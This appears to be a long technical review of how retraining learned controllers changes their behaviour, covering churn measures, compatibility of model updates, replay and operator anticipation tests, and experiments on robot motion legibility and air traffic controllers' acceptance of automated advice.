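Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. Churn stayed high when they fixed the training data or replaced the program's moving targets with recorded returns. It fell sharply when they trained a linear function instead of a deep network. They think churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. A training method that widened the gap between the best and second-best moves also reduced churn, which supports the idea that near-ties are part of the cause.

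Churn can be useful during training because it makes a program try different moves. When Schaul and colleagues removed both churn and deliberate random moves from the program's behavior, its performance collapsed in most games. Engineers may therefore want to allow churn while the controller learns in a simulator, and focus on stability when they choose a version to release.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in other common algorithms too, including PPO and SAC. They measure it on a set $B$ of reference states outside the current training batch:

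$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} d\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(s),\, \pi_{\text{old}}(s)\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between two moves or two sets of probabilities. Their method, CHAIN, adds a penalty on this quantity to training. It reduced churn and usually improved performance as well. With the penalty on the policy, for example, IQL, the offline method also used on the polymerization reactor, scored higher on five of six maze tasks. But CHAIN only compares successive versions within a run. Thousands of small changes can still add up to a controller that operators don't recognize.

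### When a more accurate update hurts the team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how an update affects the people who rely on a system. Online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with advice from a program called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or give up any earnings on it to get the correct answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice lost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

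Halfway through 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin made only a subset of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares. For others, it made errors on objects it used to get right. The first kind of update, a compatible one, improved workers' results. Workers who got the second kind did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again.

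Under these payments, the effect could be large. A worker who knows exactly which fifth of the objects to avoid earns $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ cents per object. Suppose the new errors, 15% of all objects, are all among those the worker trusts. The worker then averages 0.2 cents per object, earning 4 cents on 65% of objects and losing 16 cents on 15%. The team loses almost all its earnings until the worker notices the change, even though Marvin is more accurate.

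Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict repeat offenses, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. To raise compatibility, they increased the training loss for errors on cases the old model got right. At first, compatibility rose with little drop in performance, but further gains reduced performance more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs worked less well, because the new model also copied the old one's mistakes.

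*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users. Even with the best variant for each user, the trade-off improved by anywhere from about 4% to 60%. This approach would be hard to use in a plant, where several crews share one controller.

The experiment with Marvin differs from control-room work. Workers saw the result of every decision immediately, and they had to know when the program would be wrong, not what it would do next. A plant also rarely has only one correct action. If the old controller cooled the water by half a degree and the new one turns on another tower fan, both may be right, and the compatibility score would not reflect the change in behavior.

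### Updates to language models

Researchers now use a closely related measure for language models, called the negative flip rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines it as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, which is $1-C$. The paper examined multiple-choice and math questions and found no universal signal that predicts these regressions. Running both versions on the same cases therefore seems safer than trying to predict which ones an update will break.

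*RAGFlip* (2026) counts negative flips when developers replace a system's document retriever without retraining the rest. A plant could have a similar problem if engineers replaced the forecast that feeds a controller but left the policy unchanged.

A model update can change many answers while barely changing average accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers that are right 90% and 91% of the time, which may disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%. That calculation assumes only two possible answers. With more, two models can also disagree when both are wrong.

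### Ways to preserve behavior and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to start training from the old policy instead of random weights. This also shortens training, but the new policy can drift away from the old one, as one of the Diplomacy programs did when it trained without a penalty. Starting from the old policy can also keep the controller on a poor strategy, such as filling the tank at night, when a better one is very different.

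Penalizing departures from the old policy gives more control. The penalty can be the KL penalty described earlier, with the old controller as the reference policy. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) showed that training a classifier partly to match the old model's outputs is equivalent to limiting churn explicitly. The old controller is a more exact reference than a model of the operators, but staying close to it still gives up some of the benefit of the new data and preserves old faults.

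Engineers also have to decide which old version to use as the reference. If every release reverses the direction of 2% of moves from the one before, ten releases could reverse up to 20% compared with the controller that operators first learned. Always using the original as the reference prevents this drift, but the original becomes less suitable as the plant changes. A reasonable compromise is to keep the same reference until operators have had time to learn a new version.

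Combining several policies reduces the effect of chance in training. Suppose that in some state each training run has an 80% chance of preferring to start a second chiller, independently of the others. Two single policies then disagree 32% of the time, while two groups of five that decide by majority vote disagree only 11% of the time. This takes five times as much training and more computation for each move. Voting doesn't help when each run is equally likely to prefer either option, because two groups still disagree half the time. Averaging the policies' moves can also produce a move that none of them would choose, such as starting to fill the tank at six in the evening.

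Some methods take less compute than a full ensemble. Adam (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, combines the old model's output with the new one's, which reduced churn in image, text and tabular data. *RAGFlip* describes work by Schumann and colleagues that averages the weights of the old and new networks, so only one has to run. Both methods keep some of the old model's behavior in use after the data have changed.

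Hussing and colleagues instead changed training so that separate runs would produce similar policies. Their method, QED, makes a policy choose more randomly wherever two estimates of an action's value differ. If the randomness setting $\alpha$ is at least the largest difference between two runs' value estimates divided by $\kappa$, the KL divergence between their policies is provably at most $2\kappa$. A training run has no access to other runs' estimates, so QED uses the difference between two networks' estimates within the same run. It reduced the divergence between policies about a hundredfold. At the strictest setting, the return fell by roughly 5% with one algorithm and over 10% with another, but looser settings could achieve much of the reduction in divergence without lowering the return.

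Agreement of this kind doesn't always help an operator. Suppose one run values two moves at 10.1 and 10.0, and another run reverses those values. With $\kappa = 0.5$, each policy chooses its higher-valued move 62% of the time, and the divergence between the policies is only 0.12. But they would make the same move just 47% of the time, because both choose almost at random. Hussing and colleagues found that the moves themselves also became more similar in their robot tasks, so the gain there was more than added randomness.

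Engineers can also release new versions less often. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats retraining as a decision to make at each time step rather than a scheduled event. Suppose the amount a controller wastes per week grows by 10 dollars each week after a release, and each release costs 2,000 dollars in testing and operator training. Waiting $T$ weeks between releases then costs an average of $5T + 2000/T$ dollars a week, which is lowest at 20 weeks. Weekly releases would cost about ten times as much. But an update after 20 weeks may change the controller more than a weekly update would, so the cost of a release could rise with the wait.

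### A replay test

Before a release, engineers can run both policies on the same recorded states of the plant and count the differences that operators would notice. This is the churn calculation that Tang and Berseth use, with plant history as the reference set. For a chilled-water plant, the test could work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 states from at least a year of the historian, including weather, load and current set points. (A thousand consecutive five-minute states would cover only three and a half days.)
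2. Give each state to the old policy and the new one, with the same past readings and forecasts, and record both moves.
3. Count a reversed direction if one policy raises a set point by at least 0.1 °C and the other lowers it by at least 0.1 °C.
4. Count a large difference if the new set points are more than 1 °C apart, and an equipment difference if only one policy starts or stops a machine.
5. Report the counts separately for each operating region.

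An invented result shows why the regions matter.

| Operating region | States | Reversed directions | Large differences | Equipment differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 500 | 10 (2%) | 5 (1%) | 5 (1%) |
| Medium load | 350 | 40 (11%) | 21 (6%) | 14 (4%) |
| Heavy load | 150 | 70 (47%) | 45 (30%) | 18 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 71 (7%) | 37 (4%) |

The two policies can still have the same mean energy use. Suppose a plant model predicts that the new policy uses 5 kW less in the 70 reversed states at heavy load, 7 kW more in the other 50, and the same amount everywhere else. The savings and losses each total 350 kW, so they cancel. Energy use could even be equal in every state. If the best set point is 6.5 °C and the cost curve is symmetrical around it, a policy that goes down to 6.2 °C uses as much energy as one that goes up to 6.8 °C.

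With 1,000 independent states, a 12% reversal rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Estimates for small regions are less certain. If a region has 30 states and no reversals, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. It would make sense to add states from heat waves and equipment failures, when operators are most likely to take over, and report their results separately.

The counts also need a baseline, which engineers can get by retraining on the old data with a new seed. If that reverses 10% of moves, most of the 12% is probably due to chance, and voting among several policies may remove much of it. If it reverses only 1%, the new data are probably the cause, and engineers can look for the reason in the heavy-load records.

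Replay, like the match rate between an agent and the operators, covers only states that earlier moves led to. Engineers should therefore run both policies for several days in a simulator, starting from the same conditions, to see whether small differences add up until a tank is full at a time when it used to be empty. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found policies that visited the same states and chose the same actions but relied on different inputs. Even policies that match perfectly in testing could therefore choose different actions when a sensor fails or the weather leaves its usual range.

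### Management of change in hazardous plants

The process safety standard from OSHA, the US workplace regulator, requires plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes this requirement, along with a similar clause in an industry standard for automatic safety systems. A parallel environmental rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *management of change* (2024), lists five points to address before any change, and these fit a retrained controller fairly well.

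| Point in the rule | What it could mean for a retrained controller |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why engineers retrained it, and on which data |
| Impact on safety and health | Replay and simulator results, especially near limits |
| Operating procedures | New instructions where the controller's behavior has changed |
| Necessary time period | A trial period, with the old version ready to restore |
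| Authorization | Who approves the release |

The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", which the text at omb.report defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". If the specification lists only the controller's inputs, outputs and limits, a plant's managers could argue that new weights satisfy it. This argument seems weak because a new pump of the same model delivers the same flow as the old one, whereas a retrained policy may reverse nearly half its moves at heavy load. Official guidance also treats any alteration that could affect control of the process as a change, even if it is temporary. The safer reading is that retraining needs a review unless the specification covers behavior and tests show that the new version still meets it.

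The OSHA standard also requires employers to inform and train affected operators before the changed part of the process starts up, and to consult employees when developing safety procedures. These requirements would be hard to meet if a controller retrained daily, as the commercial cooling controller does. A hazardous plant could approve a retraining procedure once, set limits on the replay counts in each region, and fully review only the updates that exceed them. It isn't clear that an inspector would accept this, since the rules don't mention learned controllers. The limits would also have to apply to the total change since operators were last trained. Otherwise, a year of small approved updates could add up to a large change that operators haven't been told about.

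## Experiments in which people predict a machine's next move

To find out whether operators can foresee what a machine will do, experimenters have to make people commit to a prediction before it moves. A replay test can't measure this because it only counts how often two controllers disagree. Robotics researchers have run prediction experiments with novices and robot arms, and their methods would be fairly easy to adapt to a control room.

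### Guessing where a robot arm is going

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test their definitions of predictable and legible motion. In each video, a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects close together. The version of the motion that scored higher on the predictability formula went more directly to the object, while the version that scored higher on legibility swung away from the wrong object.

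Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, then named it. Wrong answers scored 0, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. The average score was 6.75 for the legible motion and 5.73 for the predictable one, while random guesses at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, since the type of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

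Other participants saw the starting position, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. The predictable motion scored 0.8 points higher on average. HERB was the exception. The formula rated its direct reach as more predictable (0.54 compared with 0.42), but people found the swinging reach at least as close to what they had imagined. Follow-up interviews showed that they had their own ideas about how such a robot would move. An engineer who guesses what plant operators expect could make the same mistake, and would find out only by asking them.

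In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa varied how much extra cost, calculated from squared speed, the dot could incur to make its goal clear. Legibility scores rose until the limit on this cost reached 40 and then leveled off. At a limit of 320, most people answered either almost at once or at the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of the path. Accuracy and confidence were higher at 40 than at 320 or with no extra cost, and at 320 people were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. The study doesn't report how much longer the legible paths were.

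### Working with the robot

Identifying a robot's goal early is useful only if people can act on it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with the robot HERB. The robot reached for a colored cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with predictable motion, legible motion and motion from an ordinary planner that only avoids collisions.

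When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups were far apart, the type of motion made no difference. Participants also finished the order sooner with legible motion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some who had identified the cup early looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained. All motions lasted equally long by design, so the experiment could not show whether legible motion slows the robot down.

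Liu and colleagues tested how well people could tell what an assistive robot arm had inferred about their goal. In a simulated version, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two nearby targets, with the program helping them. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked which target it had inferred. Participants answered correctly in 54% of trials when the program took the most direct route, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were correct in 96% of trials with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with a high weight. These results may somewhat overstate how much legibility helped participants read the motion, because they knew their own target and could assume that the program had inferred it correctly.

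In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible motion took 12% longer (11.1 seconds compared with 9.9), but participants had to steer 27% less. Liu and colleagues didn't pause the arm to ask questions because stopping it would have disrupted the task and raised safety risks. Pausing a plant would cause the same problems, so its tests should be run on a simulator.

In the simulation, some participants found the motion with the highest legibility weight too assertive. Average ratings of the collaboration were about the same for the highest and moderate weights (6.95 and 7.00 out of 10). A little legibility therefore brought most of the benefit, much as it did in the experiment with the dot.

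### Learned policies and computed scores

In all these experiments, the robot chose its legible motion by optimizing a formula that researchers had written. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could be harder to predict, since nothing forces it to behave as regularly. Wallkötter and colleagues describe work by Busch and colleagues that is closer to a learned controller. It trains a robot's policy with a reward that depends on people's guesses about the robot's goal.

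The studies of learned policies described earlier used a program or a computed score instead of people. For example, Jacquet Crétides and colleagues scored legibility by how far the robot stayed from the wrong object, giving more weight to the start of the path.

By this measure, an older learned policy called Legibility Diffuser scored 0.89 in ambiguous reaching tasks, well above theirs, but its efficiency score was only 0.13, less than a third of theirs. The distance score does not fall when a detour becomes absurd, but people do react to such detours, like the participants who thought the dot was going to neither object. These scores can help engineers discard poor designs with little effort, but a high score is not evidence that anyone would understand the robot.

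None of these studies tested process operators. Their participants had only two to four possible goals to consider, and each motion lasted only seconds. An operator has to predict how several set points and machines will change over hours, usually while doing something else.

### An anticipation test for a control room

An anticipation test puts the question to operators directly. It needs a plant simulator, the learned controller and operators who know the plant. For a chilled-water plant, it could run like this:

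1. Let the controller run the simulated plant while an operator watches the normal screens, with any display of the controller's plans covered.
2. Pause at a time drawn at random beforehand.
3. Ask whether the chilled-water set point will be higher, lower or unchanged in half an hour, counting anything within 0.1 °C as unchanged.
4. Ask how large the change will be.
5. Ask whether the next start or stop of a chiller will come within 15 minutes, between 15 minutes and an hour from now, or later.
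6. Ask how sure the operator is of each answer, then resume the simulation and record what happens.

The half hour matters because most controllers change little from one step to the next. An operator who always answered "unchanged" for the next step would nearly always be right, so an operator who predicted perfectly would score barely higher. The agent that never changed anything matched operators in the same way.

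With a longer interval there is more to predict, but the results still need comparing with the guess that nothing changes. Suppose ten operators each answer at 20 pauses and get the direction right 150 times out of 200, or 75%. The set point stays the same after 120 of the pauses, so always answering "unchanged" would have been right 60% of the time. The skill is the share of that guess's errors that the operators avoid:

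$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.375$$

A skill of 1 means the operators predicted perfectly, 0 means they did no better than assuming no change, and a negative value means they did worse.

If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on the accuracy is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

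The true accuracy is therefore probably between 69% and 81%, and the skill between about 0.23 and 0.53. But answers from the same operator are unlikely to be fully independent, and a correlation of 0.1 between them would widen the margin on accuracy from six points to about ten. Adding operators would reduce this margin more than adding pauses for the same ten people.

Two crews could each give the same 150 correct answers but differ in what they predict well. One might recognize all 120 quiet periods but foresee only 30 of the 80 changes. The other might foresee 60 of the changes but wrongly predict a change in 30 of the quiet periods. Both have a skill of 0.375, but the second crew is much better at anticipating when the controller will act. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for periods with and without a change.

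Size and timing need separate scores. For size, one can divide the operators' average error by the average actual change, counting periods without a change as zero, and subtract the result from 1. If the set point changes by 0.4 °C on average and the operators' answers are off by 0.3 °C on average, the skill is 0.25. The first formula also works for timing, with "later than an hour" as the guess that nothing changes.

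Researchers would run the test on both the original and the modified controller to find out whether the modified one is easier to predict. With 200 independent answers for each, accuracies of 75% and 65% differ by ten points with a margin of about nine, so a smaller test could easily miss a modest improvement. A penalty on moves can also change the baseline. If the smoother controller leaves its set point alone after 80% of pauses, always predicting no change is right 80% of the time. Operators who are right 85% of the time then have a skill of only 0.25, even though they are surprised less often. It is useful to report both measures because accuracy shows how often operators will be surprised, while skill indicates how well they understand the controller.

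A human comparison would also help. An experienced operator could run the simulator while colleagues predict the operator's moves. If the colleagues are right only 80% of the time, it makes little sense to require 95% accuracy when people predict the controller's moves.

### Results that would mislead

Results from routine operation can hide poor predictions in the cases that matter most. Suppose 160 of the 200 pauses occur in ordinary conditions and 40 follow a disturbance, such as a pump trip or a sudden rise in load.

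| Condition | Pauses | Correct answers | Correct if nothing changes | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 160 | 136 (85%) | 112 (70%) | 0.50 |
| Disturbance | 40 | 14 (35%) | 8 (20%) | 0.19 |
| All | 200 | 150 (75%) | 120 (60%) | 0.375 |

The overall result is the same as before, but these operators mispredict about two-thirds of the time when they are most likely to take over. They would have scored 85% on a test without disturbances. The estimate for disturbances has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it would be better to include more disturbances than occur naturally and report their results separately.

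The timing and choice of questions can hint at the answer. If the experimenter pauses only before interesting moves, operators soon learn that a pause means something is about to happen. If the experimenter asks about the second chiller only when it is about to start, operators learn to expect a start whenever they are asked about it. Pausing at random and using a fixed set of questions avoids both problems. Even then, operators who know that a question is coming will probably watch more closely than on a normal shift, so the test is likely to overestimate how well they predict moves in everyday work. Giving them other work between pauses would make the test more realistic.

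Operators also get better at the test with practice, which will account for some of the improvement if they always see the old controller before the modified one. Half of them should see the modified one first. The weather and loads should also differ each time, because an operator who recognizes a recorded day could predict the controller's next move from memory. In the tea experiment, one participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order every round, and identified the cup almost at once even with the confusing motion.

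Asking people before the machine moves is also important. Participants in the tea experiment rated the legible motion at least as predictable as the direct one, and their ratings of predictability and legibility had a correlation of 0.91. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people had come to see whichever motion helped them as the one they would have expected. To test this, they asked 16 other people to imagine the motion before choosing between videos, and about 70% of the choices were for the direct motion. Operators who like a controller may similarly say afterward that its moves were obvious, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for asking them to predict the moves.

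### Learning an unfamiliar controller by watching it

All this assumes that the controller has to adapt to its operators. If operators could learn to predict what any consistent controller will do, the plant could pay to train them instead and keep the full savings.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this idea with the robot HERB in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*. Participants first looked at the robot's starting position, imagined how its arm would reach for a bottle, and either picked the matching video from three clearly different motions or answered "none". They then watched 13 examples of the robot reaching for bottles in different places, with instructions to learn how it moves, and took the test again. One group of 25 saw a fairly natural motion, while another group of 24 saw the robot use its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would.

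| Motion | Correct before practice | Correct after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly natural | 62% | 77% |
| Less natural | 34% | 48% |

Guessing at random among the three videos would be right 33% of the time. Practice raised accuracy by about 15 points in both groups, but accuracy was already 28 points higher for the more natural motion before anyone had practiced. People who had never seen the robot therefore predicted its more natural motion better than trained people predicted the less natural one. When the more natural motion was among the options, people who had trained on the other motion still chose it slightly more often than the one they had trained on, 48% compared with 43%.

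More practice didn't close the gap. When Dragan and Srinivasa gave new groups 21 or 29 examples of the less natural motion, accuracy after practice was no higher. It was lower with 29, though they caution that this could be due to chance or to the particular examples added. They also note that the first test may have drawn people's attention to situations that came up again later, which would make practice look more effective than it is.

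In the group with natural motion, participants were 84% accurate after practice for bottle positions that had appeared in the examples, but practice did not improve their accuracy for two positions at the edge of the table that the examples left out. They didn't seem to notice this limit. When asked about new situations, they rated their improvement at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence at 5.8. They rated their confidence only after practice, so the change in confidence is unknown.

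Practice also changed how people behaved around the real robot. Sixteen volunteers stood as close to it as they could while feeling sure that the arm would not hit them. After watching the examples, they stood about 19 cm closer. Their ratings of how comfortable they felt working beside the robot barely changed, so a survey alone would not have revealed the difference. On average they had judged the safe distance well, but eight of the 16 now stood too close. That increase was only marginally significant, but it points to a risk for plants, since an operator who has correctly predicted a controller a hundred times may no longer be checking it when its behavior changes.

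Unlike these participants, operators already know the plant, watch the controller for months and see what follows from each move. A study using fifty minutes of videos can't measure how well someone would know a controller after a year. But even a year contains few heat waves, and the robot results suggest that operators can't rely on mild days to learn what the controller does on extreme ones. A simulator could show them 50 extreme days in a week. The anticipation test would also be useful for this training, with the right answer shown after each pause, provided that the final test uses days the operators haven't seen.

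Retraining the controller limits how long this learning remains useful. If operators need eight weeks to learn a new version and engineers release one every 20 weeks, operators spend 40% of their time with a controller they are still learning. Practice therefore seems most promising when the controller is already fairly regular and rarely changes its behavior. Changing the controller would probably help more than training the operators if they find its behavior as unnatural as the shoulder-heavy reach.

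## Experiments in which air traffic controllers judge advice that matches their own strategy

Air traffic controllers, unlike the volunteers who watched robot arms in the prediction experiments, have habits of their own that a machine can match. They train for years to keep aircraft apart, and most conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other) have several safe solutions. Researchers can therefore show controllers a machine's solution that either copies their own or safely resolves the conflict in a different way, and see which they accept.

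These experiments test strategic conformance, which Westin defines in *Strategic Conformance* (2017) as the degree to which a decision aid's apparent problem-solving style matches the operator's. The style is "apparent" because people see only the solution and infer the reasoning behind it. A machine could reach the same solution as the operator for different reasons and then choose differently in new conditions, just as two retrained policies can match in testing and later diverge.

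### Disguised replays of people's own solutions

The first experiment was part of MUFASA, a European project on air traffic automation. It avoided the problem of building a program that thinks like a particular person by replaying that person's own solutions. Sixteen air traffic controllers at Shannon in Ireland took part, three of them still finishing their on-the-job training. The experiment took four weeks:

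1. In the first week, participants solved conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute scenarios. These were really four scenarios in four versions each, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice.
3. In the last week, the same people worked through 16 scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. In eight, it proposed the participant's own earlier solution. In the other eight, it proposed a colleague's solution, which also worked but changed a different aircraft, or made a different kind of change, or turned the aircraft the other way.

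Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal. They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to their own and 5.9 seconds for the others. They also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings. In interviews afterward, they said they had not recognized the replays. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) had already reported the same three benefits.

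Heavy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as matching the controller's own solution did. Participants accepted 74.6% of proposals in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests this may be because they had less time to evaluate the proposals. A high approval rate during a plant disturbance could likewise mean that operators were too busy to check the proposals closely.

The geometry of the conflicts also weakens the comparison between own and colleagues' solutions because, as Westin acknowledges, it made some solutions arguably better than others. Suppose 12 of the 16 people solve a conflict one way and four another way, and that everyone, whatever their own habit, accepts the popular solution 80% of the time and the other one 50% of the time. The popular solution then makes up three quarters of the "own" proposals but only a quarter of the "colleague's" ones. People would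 accept 72.5% of their own solutions and 57.5% of their colleagues', close to the real results, even though nobody favors their own style. The experiment therefore shows that people accept their own solutions more often, but not how much of the difference comes from personal strategy.

The professional controllers also rejected about one in four of their own solutions when they thought a machine had produced them. Westin counts 64 rejections among 256 replays (25%), while the project page for the follow-up, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives 61 (23.8%). The count of 64 fits the other published figures better, because it leaves 192 acceptances, which together with the 145 for colleagues' solutions make up the 337 that Westin reports in total.

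### Experts who don't repeat themselves

Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*: people might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might be biased against advice from a machine or from anyone else, or the display might not have made the advice clear enough. The 14 Swedish participants were five experienced air traffic controllers and nine trainees. Each participant saw the same conflict four times, disguised to look different. Two aircraft approached each other at right angles with the same speed and equal room to maneuver, so neither was the obvious one to turn.

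Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, analyzed the solutions at several levels of detail. At the broadest level, they compared whether a participant turned the chosen aircraft behind the other one or in front of it. Eleven of the 14 participants did the same thing in at least three of their four attempts, but about nine would do so by tossing a coin. Six did the same thing all four times, which is stronger evidence of consistency because coin tossing would produce only about two.

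Participants were much less consistent in the details. Over four attempts, eight chose each of the two aircraft twice. Only three chose the same aircraft, type of change and direction in at least three attempts, and only one of them did so in all four. Random choices between two aircraft and two directions would also give about three such participants. Eight people always made their first move within the same 15-second window, while the other six spread theirs over 22 to 35 seconds.

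Participants' accounts of how they would solve a conflict didn't always match how they had solved it. One of the most common solutions, making up 34% of the total, was to turn one particular aircraft right so that it passed behind the other. When the researchers later showed participants a picture of the conflict and asked how they would solve it, nobody described sending that aircraft behind the other. Engineers who interview plant operators about their habits should therefore check the answers against the plant's data historian.

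This inconsistency limits how well any machine can copy an expert. Suppose someone turns aircraft A 70% of the time and aircraft B 30% of the time, with no visible reason for the difference. A randomly chosen replay of a past decision matches what they would do now only

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$$

of the time. A program that always proposes turning A matches 70% of the time, and no program can do better without knowing the reason for the exceptions. For the same reason, a plant controller that always makes the crew's usual move will match the crew more often than one that draws its moves at random from a model of their habits. The details that experts don't repeat may also be details they don't care about. If so, a controller could choose those details for efficiency and copy only the broad pattern, such as which chiller starts first.

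Inconsistency is a plausible cause of the rejected replays, but the evidence for it is indirect because the people in the follow-up weren't the ones who had rejected their own solutions. Another possible cause, according to Westin, is that some participants learned from the first session and came to see their early solutions as poor. According to the follow-up paper, some of the "own" solutions in the first experiment combined several attempts, so participants may never have produced the exact solutions they rejected.

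### The label on the advice and the display

To test for bias against machines, the researchers told the five experienced participants that some of the advice came from another air traffic controller and some from automation. The participants accepted 19 of 20 proposals. The one they rejected was a participant's own solution, labeled as coming from automation. With so few rejections, the test couldn't show whether the label or the match with their own strategy affected acceptance. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they didn't agree with, so acceptance isn't a reliable sign of agreement.

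On a questionnaire, these participants tended to say that the "human" source's solutions were more like their own, although Westin and colleagues report that the solutions were identical under both labels. Only five people answered, but the label alone may have changed their answers, which is another reason to be wary of questionnaires.

The nine trainees compared a display of the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed with one that showed the safe headings at all speeds together. They found the second easier to understand, but it had no measurable effect on acceptance. They accepted 77.8% of proposals in their own style and 66.7% of the others. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), which covers nine trainees in the same experiment, reports that the effect of conformance was not significant.

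That result doesn't contradict the first study. The two percentages stand for 14 and 12 acceptances out of 18. The margin of error on the difference is about 30 points, so the test could easily have missed an effect as large as the 18 points at Shannon. The trainees were also less consistent than the experienced participants, so their own style is harder to identify. And they had recorded their solutions with the first display, while the second encouraged more changes of speed, so they may no longer have chosen the same solutions.

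### MAHALO and its three kinds of advice

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with computer models. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes experiments with 34 air traffic controllers. Two were excluded because of data errors, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each participant first solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six scenarios six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a program that handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict.

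The proposals came from three sources:

- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many participants. It received an image of the conflict and chose which aircraft to turn and by roughly how much, in steps of about five degrees.
- Personal advice should have come from a similar network for each person, but there was too little data to train one properly. The researchers instead looked for patterns in each participant's solutions and wrote the advice from those.
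- Optimized advice ignored what people did. A reinforcement learning agent adjusted an existing conflict-avoidance algorithm to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

The researchers combined each kind of advice with three levels of transparency. The first showed only the proposed heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third also explained in words how far apart the aircraft would pass. With two scenarios, this made 18 runs per person. Participants could accept a proposal, change it slightly or replace it, and those in Sweden could also reject it. All participants then rated how much they agreed with the proposal and how similar it was to what they would have done.

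| Experiment | Separation the optimized advice aimed for (nautical miles) | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 | Optimized above personal and group |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 | Personal and optimized above group |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 | Personal and group above optimized |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalization makes an advisory system more acceptable. The agreement ratings only partly support this, because personal advice wasn't rated higher than both alternatives in any of the four cases. In Italy, it did clearly worse than optimized advice in scenario A, where participants changed the planned separation by an average of 1.62 nautical miles after personal advice and 0.54 after optimized advice.

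But the personal advice in that scenario seems to have imitated the participants poorly. They rated the optimized advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice was, and the difference was significant when they saw only the proposed heading. Their preference for optimized advice is therefore compatible with a preference for familiar solutions. The result mainly shows that a model meant to imitate a person doesn't necessarily behave like that person.

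### Six samples and a preferred distance

Each personal model was based on six solutions to the same conflict. A few participants solved it almost identically every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart the two aircraft passed. Six runs are too few to estimate such a person's habits precisely. If someone turned the first aircraft in four runs out of six, their long-run rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Estimating a rate near two thirds to within ten percentage points would take about 85 runs. A plant's data historian holds far more than 85 decisions, though perhaps not 85 by the same operator under similar conditions.

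The optimized advice also differed between the two countries, because the researchers had given the learning agent different options. In Italy, the advice appeared about 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a small turn with a tighter separation than most people used. In Sweden, it appeared after 96 to 114 seconds and left a gap of over ten nautical miles. The label "optimized" therefore covered two different styles of advice, so the mixed results are weak evidence about whether professionals accept optimization in general.

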